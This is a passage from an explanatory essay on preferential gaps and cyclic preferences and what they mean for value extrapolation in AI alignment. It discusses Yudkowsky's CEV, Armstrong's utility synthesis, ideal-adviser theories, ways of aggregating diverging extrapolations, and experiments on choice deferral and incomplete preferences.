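# Incomplete and Incoherent Preferences in Value Extrapolation

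## What is the difference between a missing ranking and a contradictory one?

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want if they knew more and had reflected further, so that an AI system can act on that rather than on what the person asks for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes aiming an AI at the wishes humankind would share after such reflection, and gives a simple example. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B. Fred's wish is clear and he lacks only a fact. Extrapolation usually has to start from all of a person's present rankings, which can be defective in two ways. Some pairs of options have no ranking, because the person has never compared them or has compared them at length without reaching a verdict. Other rankings contradict each other. *A Statistical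 Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that people often choose intransitively, and even in circles, while fully accepting the rule they break. Extrapolation usually aims to produce a utility function, which assigns one number to each option and so ranks every pair without circles. Anyone who wants a utility function therefore has to deal with both defects, and there is no reason to expect the same treatment to suit both.

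### The basic relations

A person *weakly prefers* X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when they rank X at least as high as Y. The other preference relations can be defined from this one. For any two options X and Y, we can ask whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X, which gives four possible pairs of answers.

| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | Name | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
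| yes | yes | indifference (X and Y are level) | X ~ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference and indifference this way. The term "preferential gap" appears in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of the standard axioms of rational preference. In ordinary speech, people describe both of the last two rows by saying "I don't prefer one to the other", which causes a good deal of confusion.

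Three further terms describe a whole set of rankings rather than a single pair:

- *Completeness*: for every X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A single gap breaks it.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Cycle*: a series of weak preferences that returns to its starting point with at least one strict step on the way, as in X ≽ Y ≽ Z ≻ X.

The strict step is essential. Three options that are all level with one another also form a ring, and a harmless one.

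### Two examples

In the gap example, a person is choosing between a teaching post (T) and a research post (R). The school then offers a small raise on the teaching post, which creates a third option (T+). The person prefers T+ to T, but they do not rank R above, below or level with either of them. In symbols, T+ ≻ T, R ∥ T and R ∥ T+.

In the cycle example, a person is choosing a home. They prefer a city flat (F) to a suburban house (H) by 3 units of strength, the house to a village cottage (C) by 2, and the cottage to the flat by 1. These preferences form the cycle F ≻ H ≻ C ≻ F. Their strengths don't affect whether there is a cycle, but they matter when someone has to decide which of the three preferences to drop.

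Each example has only one of the two defects. The house-hunter has ranked every pair, so their preferences are complete. The job-seeker's rankings are transitive, and so contain no circle, because the only two different options they rank are T+ and T. The missing ranking does not stop the job-seeker from acting. They will sign one of the contracts on the day the offers expire, and they may do so without having come to prefer it.

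### The small-improvement test

Suppose the job-seeker has said only that they prefer neither T nor R. That leaves indifference and a gap both open. The standard way to separate them is to improve one option slightly and ask again:

1. The person prefers neither T to R nor R to T.
2. The person prefers T+ to T.
3. The person does not prefer T+ to R.
4. Suppose T and R were level. Then T+ would be above something level with R, and by transitivity T+ would be above R. Step 3 rules this out.
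5. So T and R are not level. Step 1 has already excluded a strict preference, and what remains is a gap.

Step 4 relies on the idea that a small improvement to either option breaks a true tie. Someone indifferent between two envelopes containing the same amount of cash would choose whichever one gained an extra coin, but the raise on the teaching post doesn't settle the choice.

Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and the device of a small improvement to Leonard Savage's decision theory of 1954. In Ruth Chang's version, the best known, neither a legal nor a philosophical career is better than the other, and adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary does not seem to make law the better career. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the test to argue that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise such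 cases. Wang also points out that a gap holds between options, not between the kinds of value they contain. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet one shopper may rank three apples and four oranges exactly level with one apple and seven oranges, while another has a gap between the same two bundles. So the difference in kind between teaching and research does not show that the job-seeker has a gap, and their answer about the raise is much better evidence.

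The test can rule out indifference but cannot prove it. Any improvement to one option settles the choice for someone who is indifferent, but when the ranking is missing, only some improvements do. Doubling the teaching salary, for example, might lead the job-seeker to choose teaching. So even if the small raise had settled the choice, the ranking might still have been missing, and the questioner would have to try a smaller raise.

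Gustafsson builds this robustness into the definition of a gap using *sourings*, versions of an option that are worse in one respect and otherwise the same (a *sweetening* is the reverse). If every souring of either option would create a preference for the other, *Money-Pump Arguments* treats the person as indifferent between them. Without some such stipulation, one could relabel every indifference in an orthodox set of preferences as a gap, and the person would behave no differently. Gustafsson also makes a more substantial assumption, that the robustness is symmetrical. If the job-seeker's gap survives some cut in the teacher's pay, it should also survive some worsening of the research post.

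Raleigh objects that step 4 relies on transitivity, and that someone who would rather keep completeness can conclude from the same three answers that the person's preferences are not transitive. The person prefers neither T nor R to the other, so by completeness they rank the two equally. They do not prefer T+ to R, so by completeness they rank R at least as high as T+. That gives R ≽ T+ ≻ T ~ R, which is a cycle. The same answers therefore imply a missing ranking if we assume transitivity, but a contradictory one if we assume completeness. Raleigh concludes that the test gives no independent reason to reject completeness as a requirement of rationality, and this seems right.

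The test works better as a tool for diagnosing a particular person, but whoever uses it must also find out whether the person regards T and R as equal or merely fails to prefer either. In the gap example, the answer is given. With real people it is an open question, since a study by Messerli and Reuter that Raleigh discusses suggests that a significant majority would violate transitivity in hard cases of this sort.

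Philosophers also disagree about what explains a positive result. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the words "better than". If the words are vague, it may be indeterminate whether teaching is better for this person. Others hold that a ranking exists but the person is unsure of it. Wang rejects that explanation for the classic example of Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, arguing that the choice would still be hard even if he knew how each option would turn out.

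The cause of a missing ranking matters for extrapolation because better information helps close some gaps but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps by how they could close. Some can close in exactly one way, typically because there was a ranking to find but the person lacked the knowledge or reflection to find it. Some can close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Others cannot close at all. The job-seeker's gap could be any of the three, since R ∥ T means only that there is no ranking at present.

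### Borderline cases

Gaps are failures of the completeness axiom, but contradictions do not correspond exactly to failures of the transitivity axiom. The table shows the two running examples beside two patterns that complicate the correspondence.

| Rankings | Complete? | Transitive? | Contains a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T+ ≻ T, R ∥ T, R ∥ T+ | no | yes | no |
| F ≻ H ≻ C ≻ F | yes | no | yes |
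| X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z, X ∥ Z | no | no | no |
| X ~ Y, Y ~ Z, X ≻ Z | yes | no | yes |

In the third row, a person ranks X above Y and Y above Z but has no ranking of X and Z. This violates transitivity, which requires X to be ranked at least as high as Z, but none of the person's preferences conflict. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions*, argue that in such a case it is reasonable to exclude Z being better than X, but that there is nothing wrong with the two being non-comparable. The person can complete the ranking by adding "X above Z" without withdrawing any preference. Adding "Z above X" or "X level with Z" would create a cycle, so the existing rankings already restrict how the missing one can be filled in. The house-hunter has already ranked every pair, so no addition can remove the contradiction while all three preferences stay.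 The condition that rules out cycles containing a strict preference is named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who proved in 1976 that a person can complete their preferences without giving any up exactly when those preferences meet it.

The fourth row looks less serious than the third but is worse. Its standard illustration is a line of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker may rank every cup level with its neighbour, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. These rankings form a cycle with 999 level steps and one strict one. No assignment of numbers can represent them all, because equal numbers for neighbours force equal numbers for the first and last cups.

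Philosophers have long taken cases like this as a reason to doubt that ties must be transitive, and each of the drinker's judgements seems sensible on its own. Together they are still contradictory, though the drinker may not really rank neighbouring cups as tied. Gustafsson, discussing a similar example with lumps of sugar, notes that neighbours can be told apart indirectly. One lump tastes noticeably different from three, but two lumps do not, so one lump and two differ in how they compare with three. If the drinker on reflection has gaps between neighbouring cups instead of ties, the cycle disappears and only the preference for the first cup over the last remains. Recording "can't tell" as a tie can therefore create a contradiction when the person only had gaps in their ranking.

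Patterns like the one in the fourth row can also combine into cycles of strict preference. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box beats the second on its red ball and ties with it on the other two. Likewise, the second beats the third only on green, and the third beats the first only on blue. The agent's preferences over the boxes therefore form a strict cycle, like those over the flat, the house and the cottage. Within each colour, however, there is only one strict preference and two ties, as in the fourth row.

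Many writers treat "intransitive" and "contradictory" as the same thing because they are the same when preferences are complete. Suppose X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, but not X ≽ Z. Completeness then requires Z ≽ X, and since X ≽ Z is false, Z ≻ X. This gives the cycle X ≽ Y ≽ Z ≻ X. Transitivity can fail without a contradiction only when some pairs of options can be left unranked.

### Different uses of "incoherent"

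In practice, a missing ranking can also look like a contradictory one, partly because of how people collect preferences. In the usual method of aligning a language model, an annotator sees two answers and must pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the annotator cannot report that the answers are incomparable. They prove that an annotator forced to choose between incomparable answers will look less than fully rational to the system learning from the choices, since the annotator may choose differently when shown the same pair again.

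Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, instead treat similar behaviour as evidence of incompleteness. They count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it is stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. If people favour one epidemic programme when outcomes are described as lives saved, and the other when outcomes are described as deaths, they have no preference between the two on this definition.

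The vocabulary is not settled either. In AI safety, "coherent" often means that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility, and by that standard the job-seeker and the house-hunter are both incoherent. Bossert and colleagues call completeness a "richness" property and reserve "coherence" for transitivity and its weaker relatives, so they would count the job-seeker as coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "cyclic" to any cycle with a strict step, but the acyclicity that Gustafsson defends forbids only cycles in which every step is strict, so the coffee drinker's preferences satisfy it. Yudkowsky uses "coherence" for agreement between the extrapolated wishes of different people and "muddle" for a single person's self-contradiction. Gaps are called "incomparability" or "incommensurability", among other names, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's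 *Incommensurable Values* finds no consensus on whether those two mean the same. Chang would add that options can be "on a par", which is a fourth way of being comparable.

From here on, preferences are *incomplete* if they have at least one preferential gap, whatever its cause. They are *contradictory* or *incoherent* if they contain a cycle of weak preferences with at least one strict step. "Intransitive" is not a synonym for either "incomplete" or "contradictory". One person can have both defects at once, as would happen if the job-seeker were also the house-hunter.

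## What does extrapolation do with gaps and contradictions, and can it create them?

Extrapolation may remove gaps and contradictions in someone's present preferences, and it may also create new ones. The two best-known proposals handle these problems differently. In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, the AI mostly refrains from acting where people's wishes are unsettled or in conflict. A 2019 research agenda by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, would remove both gaps and contradictions while constructing a single utility function.

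### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition as what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts on these wishes only where the extrapolation converges and different people's wishes agree. Which desires count also depends partly on people's wishes about their own desires. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and claims to be protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred can never justify killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

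The essay introduces three rough measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Contradictions therefore count as muddle, but muddle includes more than cyclic preferences. The person in the banana example prefers having no banana when they have one, and prefers having one when they have none. They never hold both preferences at once, so the preferences contradict each other only if someone combines them into a single ranking.

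Spread measures uncertainty about what someone would want, not gaps in their preferences. Someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow will have a definite preference then, and only the prediction is uncertain. Conversely, an observer might be sure that the job-seeker will never rank teaching against research, however long they reflect. That would be a permanent gap with no spread, and Yudkowsky has no measure for such gaps.

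The instructions for handling spread would still leave gaps in what the AI aims at. Where humankind's course is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

Muddled wishes still count, but less than clear ones. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%, since coherence is not a majority vote. Muddle, spread and distance also weaken the case for bringing something about more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose our distant future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's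 lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky revised these rules while writing the essay. Near the end, he reclassifies the rules about coherence and influence as possible features of a world people might choose to live in, which the first version of the AI need not include. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, keeps the condition of agreement, since the AI does what most people would predictably want once extrapolated.

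A comment beneath Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), an essay on extrapolating one person at a time, leaves less room for gaps. The comment, evidently by Yudkowsky, asserts that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, and that getting one out of an accurate model of a messy human takes more than adding knowledge. For example, people typically weigh a loss 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as an equal gain, and they measure both from their current situation. Experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences. According to the comment, extrapolation would have to repair such judgements by converting them into a consistent valuation of outcomes. The AI would therefore need a complete ranking, whereas the AI described in 2004 declines to guess.

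### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong aims to construct a utility function for one person at roughly one moment. He starts from the result that behaviour alone can never establish what someone prefers, because different combinations of preferences and irrational habits fit the same behaviour. He therefore looks for preferences inside the person's own mental models, and describes this as an assumption the designer chooses to make. The construction goes roughly as follows.

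1. *Collect partial preferences.* A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, as the person pictures them. Examples are wishing to be rich instead of poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging.
2. *Use short hypothetical questions to find more.* People have few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI must work out what they would say if asked. Armstrong limits it to brief questions that do not put the person in an unusual state of mind, because questioning can create preferences where none existed.
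3. *Give each one a weight.* The weight reflects how strongly the person holds the preference. Preferences about extreme and unfamiliar situations get less.
4. *Generalise.* The AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to a ranking of all possible worlds on that one criterion. A fear of muggings might become a ranking of worlds by how much violence and theft they contain.
5. *Add them up.* The AI puts these rankings on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results.
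6. *Apply meta-preferences.* These are preferences about one's own preferences. A wish to be more generous raises the weight of generous desires, and a wish for simple principles can change the method of synthesis itself. Each meta-preference may refer only to those below it, so that none can reinforce or undermine itself.

Contradictions disappear because the AI treats the collected comparisons as noisy data and fits numbers to them, and a ranking by number cannot contain a cycle. Armstrong also thinks desires are rarely so opposed that no compromise exists. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Gaps disappear in steps 4 and 5 because every world gets a score on every criterion and then a total score.

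Adding up weighted scores removes the job-seeker's gap. Suppose only pay and freedom matter. Teaching scores 1 on pay and 0 on freedom, and research scores 0 on pay and 1 on freedom. The total for teaching is then the weight on pay, and the total for research is the weight on freedom. If the weights differ, one job ranks higher. If they are equal, the jobs tie, and even a tiny raise for teaching puts it ahead. The job-seeker reported no ranking either before or after the raise, and no choice of weights can reproduce that.

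Armstrong wants the person's own mental exchange rate between preferences to set the weights. But the job-seeker may have a gap because they have no exchange rate between pay and freedom. In that case, whoever chooses the common scale also chooses the job. Armstrong accepts that the method constructs a utility function rather than discovering one, and that it could construct many different ones. He hopes the choice among them will not matter much, as long as they all avoid disaster. That may be a reasonable standard for preventing catastrophes, but it gives the job-seeker no reason to accept the answer about teaching.

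Armstrong wants a utility function for the sake of stability. He expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future, and thinks it is better to build a stable synthesis now than to let an unstable one drift until it settles. But in reply to a reader, he was unsure whether partial preferences need to become complete before the AI combines them.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) makes a different criticism of step 6. It argues that the scheme would work well if people were reliable about how to combine their preferences, but that they often say things on this subject that would be disastrous if implemented. Meta-preferences can also be missing or contradictory. Armstrong leaves the self-referential ones as an open problem. For instance, a wish that all simple meta-preferences count for less is itself a simple meta-preference. Many people would also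 reject any utility function simply because a machine told them it was theirs.

### Does a fully informed person have one ranking?

Both proposals assume there is something definite that a better-informed person would want. Philosophers have disputed this in debates about *ideal-adviser theories*, which say that a person's good is whatever a fully informed and perfectly rational version of them would advise them to pursue. Muehlhauser and Williamson trace the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. These theories use the ideal version's advice rather than its own desires because the two versions have different needs. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and have no wish to look them up.

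*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that such accounts are unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson report that one of Sobel's objections is that there are too many voices. A person's outlook changes over time, so there is a fully informed version of them for each moment, and these versions may give conflicting advice. Choosing one version seems arbitrary, while combining them requires a way to trade off their views. Assuming that they all agree would need its own argument.

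Sobel also doubts that a single adviser could gather the necessary information. Some lives can perhaps be judged only by living them, and living one may leave a person unfit to judge the next. If the job-seeker spent a simulated year teaching, they might grow attached to their pupils and then find research lonely. If they did research first, they might come to love a project and then find teaching a distraction from it. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but remembering a life from a changed outlook may be very unlike living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser insane.

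Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) questions whether such an adviser is possible. Norlin's review explains the argument by comparing two choices. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that they had no independent personality left on which to base a preference. If Rosati is right, information can create a gap, because a person who now prefers the sympathetic life might, as their own adviser, have no standpoint from which to rank the two.

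The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a simpler example of how the route could matter. Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. If the extrapolation includes the novel, the altruist becomes an egoist and endorses the result; if it leaves the novel out, they remain an altruist and are glad to have avoided it. They would approve of the route taken in either case, so their approval cannot settle which route was better. Carlsmith also notes that people may be torn about how they want to be idealised. Asking an idealised version of them to decide would be circular, like asking a group to choose a voting procedure by using the best voting procedure.

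Some of these objections set too high a standard for extrapolation. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that an ideal-adviser theory is meant to define what is good for a person, so it must give a plausible answer in every case. Extrapolation is meant only to help an AI find out what someone values, and moderate accuracy may be enough. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, similarly finds that much of the argument depends on the premise that the adviser must never err. Norlin observes that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine a fully informed adviser leads to difficulties, not that such an adviser is impossible. An adviser who knew everything the person was capable of knowing might avoid the problem altogether.

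The appeal to moderate accuracy helps less when extrapolations diverge, because an extrapolation can be accurate only if there is a fact for it to get right. *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch's comparison to a watch, whose batteries we have reason to keep charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch read, a flat battery could not make it wrong. So if reflection uncovers values a person already has, at least one of two diverging extrapolations must have gone wrong, but if reflection partly creates those values, both may be right. A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism* draws the natural conclusion that two lives are incomparable when a person's well-informed selves disagree about which to recommend.

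That reading treats a disagreement between extrapolations as a gap. This is plausible, but one adviser with no ranking differs from two advisers with opposite rankings. To turn the disagreement into one target, the designer needs a rule for combining the advisers' views, and the kind of defect that results can depend on the rule.

### Combining extrapolations that disagree

Carlsmith describes a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. The traveller pays to swap tickets around this circle, then notices the losses and settles on New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. But giving up any one of the three preferences would have removed the contradiction. Call New York A, San Francisco B and Los Angeles C, and suppose the traveller holds all three preferences equally strongly. Giving up "C over A" leaves the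 ranking ABC, from best to worst. Giving up "A over B" leaves BCA, and giving up "B over C" leaves CAB.

We now have three equally good extrapolations of one person, each without gaps or contradictions. There are several ways of combining them.

| Rule | A and B | B and C | C and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only what all three agree on | A ∥ B | B ∥ C | C ∥ A |
| Follow the majority on each pair | A ≻ B | B ≻ C | C ≻ A |
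| Give 2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third, and add | A ~ B | B ~ C | C ~ A |

The three versions disagree about every pair, so the first rule leaves every pair unranked. Under majority rule, A beats B because ABC and CAB both put it higher, and B beats C and C beats A by the same two-to-one margin. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with three versions of one person as the voters. Majority rule therefore restores the same contradiction that each extrapolation had removed from the traveller's preferences.

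If each extrapolation's ranking is transitive, unanimity can create gaps but not cycles. This is because if every extrapolation puts X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every one puts X at least as high as Z. Majority voting can create cycles, though it leaves no gaps when the number of extrapolations is odd and none of them contains ties.

Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. For example, ten options could be arranged in a circle, with each of ten extrapolations starting at a different option and ranking the rest in order around the circle. Nine of the ten extrapolations would rank any given option above the next one, so a rule that requires 90% agreement would still produce a cycle. With enough options, the same can happen at any threshold below unanimity. An AI could get such a cycle if it compared options two at a time using Arbital's condition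 that most people want the same thing. Yudkowsky's version also depends on how strong and how settled each wish is, but the cycle remains if those are equal, as they are in this example.

Adding points ties the three cities, which seems to avoid both defects, but a new option can change how the original cities rank against each other. Suppose the traveller is also offered A+, which is New York with a slightly better hotel, and every extrapolation ranks it just above A. With four options, first place is worth 3 points and last place none, so A+ scores 6, C scores 5, B scores 4 and A scores 3. Los Angeles now ranks above San Francisco because of a hotel in New York, although every extrapolation still ranks those two cities as it did before. Unanimity adds only the preference for A+ over A and leaves every other pair unranked, which is the same pattern as in the job-seeker's small-improvement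 test.

Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss a proposal, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to combine extrapolations in a kind of parliament. An AI simulates versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths of development, and some of these versions then vote and trade with one another. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew the parliament's outcome. The comment evidently by Yudkowsky calls the parliament the best model so far and adds that there can never be too many voices, though the available hardware limits how many can be modeled.

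More hardware would not help the traveller. Three thousand extrapolations divided equally among ABC, BCA and CAB would give the same results as three. If the parliament votes on two cities at a time and keeps the winner, the city that enters last always wins, so the order of the votes decides where the traveller goes. For example, A beats B and then loses to C, but if the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Trading could break the deadlock if some members cared more than others, but in this example they all care equally. A designer could also postpone the decision and keep all three rankings as a set of utility functions.

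### Does reflection remove the defects?

The case for reflection is strongest when a defect comes from ignorance or inattention. The job-seeker may have no ranking because they don't know what the research post involves, and a few facts could settle it. The traveller's contradiction lasts only until they notice what it costs. Many people also wish to be consistent, and extrapolation has to respect that wish along with their others. Sometimes reflection makes a gap irrelevant without closing it. Yudkowsky imagines someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City who, as a nicer person, would predictably move to Australia. That person no longer needs to rank the two American cities and may never do so.

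However, knowing all the facts does not give a person a way to trade off things they value for their own sake. If Wang's (2025) argument about Sartre's student is right, more information cannot close the gap in the student's preferences. The evidence of circular choice in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* also suggests that wanting to be consistent does not make someone consistent. Even someone who does become consistent, like the traveller, may have several equally good ways to do so.

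Reflection can also create more opportunities for a person's preferences to conflict. It rules out options that depended on a mistake but reveals others the person had never considered. Going from three options to ten raises the number of pairs to rank from three to 45. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* accepts that people who agree on every everyday case can reach very different conclusions when they extend their values to trolley problems or visions of utopia. Two extrapolations of one person's values could diverge in the same way. Yudkowsky recognises a related danger in extrapolating someone's wish to be better. Uncertainty about what kind of person they would want to become may affect millions of their other decisions.

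None of this shows that reflection always diverges, since nobody has run a full extrapolation of a person and the examples on both sides are imagined. But given the recent criticism, anyone who assumes a coherent endpoint bears the burden of proof. Benavoli and colleagues, also writing in 2025, argue that AI safety requires systems that can represent incomplete preferences. Yudkowsky's essay leaves open whether different reasonable starting definitions of volition would lead to the same final definition or to different ones, each consistent by its own standards.

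A person's idealised selves are much more likely to agree on some questions than on a complete ranking. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of them would devote themselves to maximising helium or eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. Extrapolation could therefore give firm guidance against some futures while leaving the job-seeker's choice unresolved.

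## Can a person's choices show which defect is present?

Extrapolation has to start from evidence about how a person ranks things now, and most of that evidence consists of choices. Economists usually infer that someone who takes X when Y was available ranks X at least as high as Y. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that this inference works only if preferences are complete. A person with no ranking of X and Y still has to take one of them, and someone with complete preferences could have taken the same one, so a single choice can't show that a ranking is missing.

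### What a forced choice hides

The job-seeker prefers the better-paid teaching post T+ to the original T, and doesn't rank the research post R against either. Suppose they hold a contract for T+ and someone offers them R in exchange. Their preferences don't rule out the swap, so they make it. The school then offers them T in exchange for R. Their preferences don't rule out this swap either, so they accept and end up with T, which they rank below the T+ they started with.

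An observer who treats each swap as a preference will record R above T+ and T above R. Together with the real preference for T+ over T, these form the cycle T+ ≻ T ≻ R ≻ T+. But the job-seeker has only one strict preference among the three posts, and a single strict preference can't form a cycle. The economist Michael Mandler modelled this situation in 2005 by separating choices from tastes, as Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) explain in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. In his model, choices are complete because people always take something, but they may be intransitive, while tastes are transitive but may be incomplete.

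Apparent cycles of this kind could be common. Suppose a questionnaire offers the job-seeker each of the three pairs once, and they toss a coin whenever they have no ranking. A quarter of the time they will choose in a circle, taking T over R, R over T+, and T+ over T. If the questionnaire offers only T and R, a hundred times, they will choose each about fifty times. Someone who is indifferent might do the same, as might someone with a faint preference who often makes mistakes. If the job-seeker instead always takes the post listed first, and the order never changes, they will appear to have a firm preference.

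The form of the question can also produce an apparent contradiction. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up costing $750,000 a year and a partial one costing $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. The two groups were different people, but if one person's answers shifted in the same way, anyone who pooled them would record each programme as better than the other.

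Prices can mislead in a similar way. Qiu (2016), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, models a person who has several utility functions and must reach one valuation. Such a person might value a painting anywhere between €40 and €80. If they are extremely cautious, they will worry when buying that it is worth only €40 and when selling that it is worth €80, so they will refuse either to buy or to sell it for €60. Psychologists often explain such behaviour by loss aversion, which Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the comment, wanted extrapolation to repair. In Qiu's model, the person's preferences are incomplete but may contain no contradiction to repair.

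### Experiments that let people avoid choosing

A forced choice conceals gaps in a person's preferences, so several experimenters have given people an alternative to choosing. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants postpone a choice between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. Participants came to two sessions and earned a small bonus if they committed themselves in the first instead of waiting for the second. Someone who did not care when they decided would have taken the bonus, so waiting showed that a participant wanted to postpone the decision. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found significant incompleteness, and Danan reports that it was stable across lotteries of different riskiness.

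However, inferring a gap in someone's preferences from their waiting requires assuming that they don't expect their tastes to change. Someone who does expect this may have a clear preference today and still pay to keep their options open. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) make this objection in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran a similar test with real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). They showed students at St Andrews 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters picked one menu for each student, who then had to make a final choice from it. A quarter of the students won the headset they chose, and winners who had earlier postponed choosing from that menu lost £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. According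 to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of the students who could postpone did so.

The students who could postpone were generally more consistent in the choices they did make. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences also explained most postponers' choices better than ordinary utility maximisation did. In the first experiment, students could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they might have postponed to gain information. The second experiment removed that reason, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that postponement alone cannot identify a gap.

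Cettolin and Riedl instead let people leave the decision to chance. Each participant made 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing their chosen colour. The first urn had a known mixture, which changed by five balls at a time from all red to all black. The second had an unknown mixture, which stayed the same throughout. Participants could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

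This experiment is the small-improvement test with balls in place of a raise. If red wins and someone is indifferent between the unknown urn and an urn with 40 red balls, they should prefer an urn with 45 red balls to the unknown one. A truly indifferent person would therefore tick the middle box at most once. But 48% of the participants ticked it at least twice, most of them on consecutive rows. Cettolin and Riedl recruited 55 people and analysed 35, after excluding those who made plainly inferior choices at either end of the list. Including everyone gave similar results.

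Two more experiments tested other explanations. When a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90% of participants ticked the middle box at most once, so careless ticking was probably not the cause. When the unknown urn's prize rose to €20, people ticked the box at higher known chances of winning, as they should if they had a range of estimates for the unknown urn.

However, some people may like randomising. Tossing a coin between the urns makes the outcome depend less on the unknown mixture, and someone with complete preferences could value that. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) designed another task to separate this motive from incomplete preferences. Among the people whose choices had been puzzling, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising. The rest fitted both descriptions. Roughly half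 of all participants had made puzzling choices, so only about a quarter of the total clearly fitted the incomplete-preference explanation. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) used a different mechanism and also found that hedging and indifference explain some deliberate randomising, and incomplete preferences explain some of the rest.

### What happens when people can say they don't know?

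Nielsen and Rigotti asked the question more directly. In their main experiment, 639 online participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Each participant made 50 comparisons with four possible answers: the first gamble ranks higher, the second ranks higher, they rank exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them. Participants also made the same 50 comparisons with only the first two answers.

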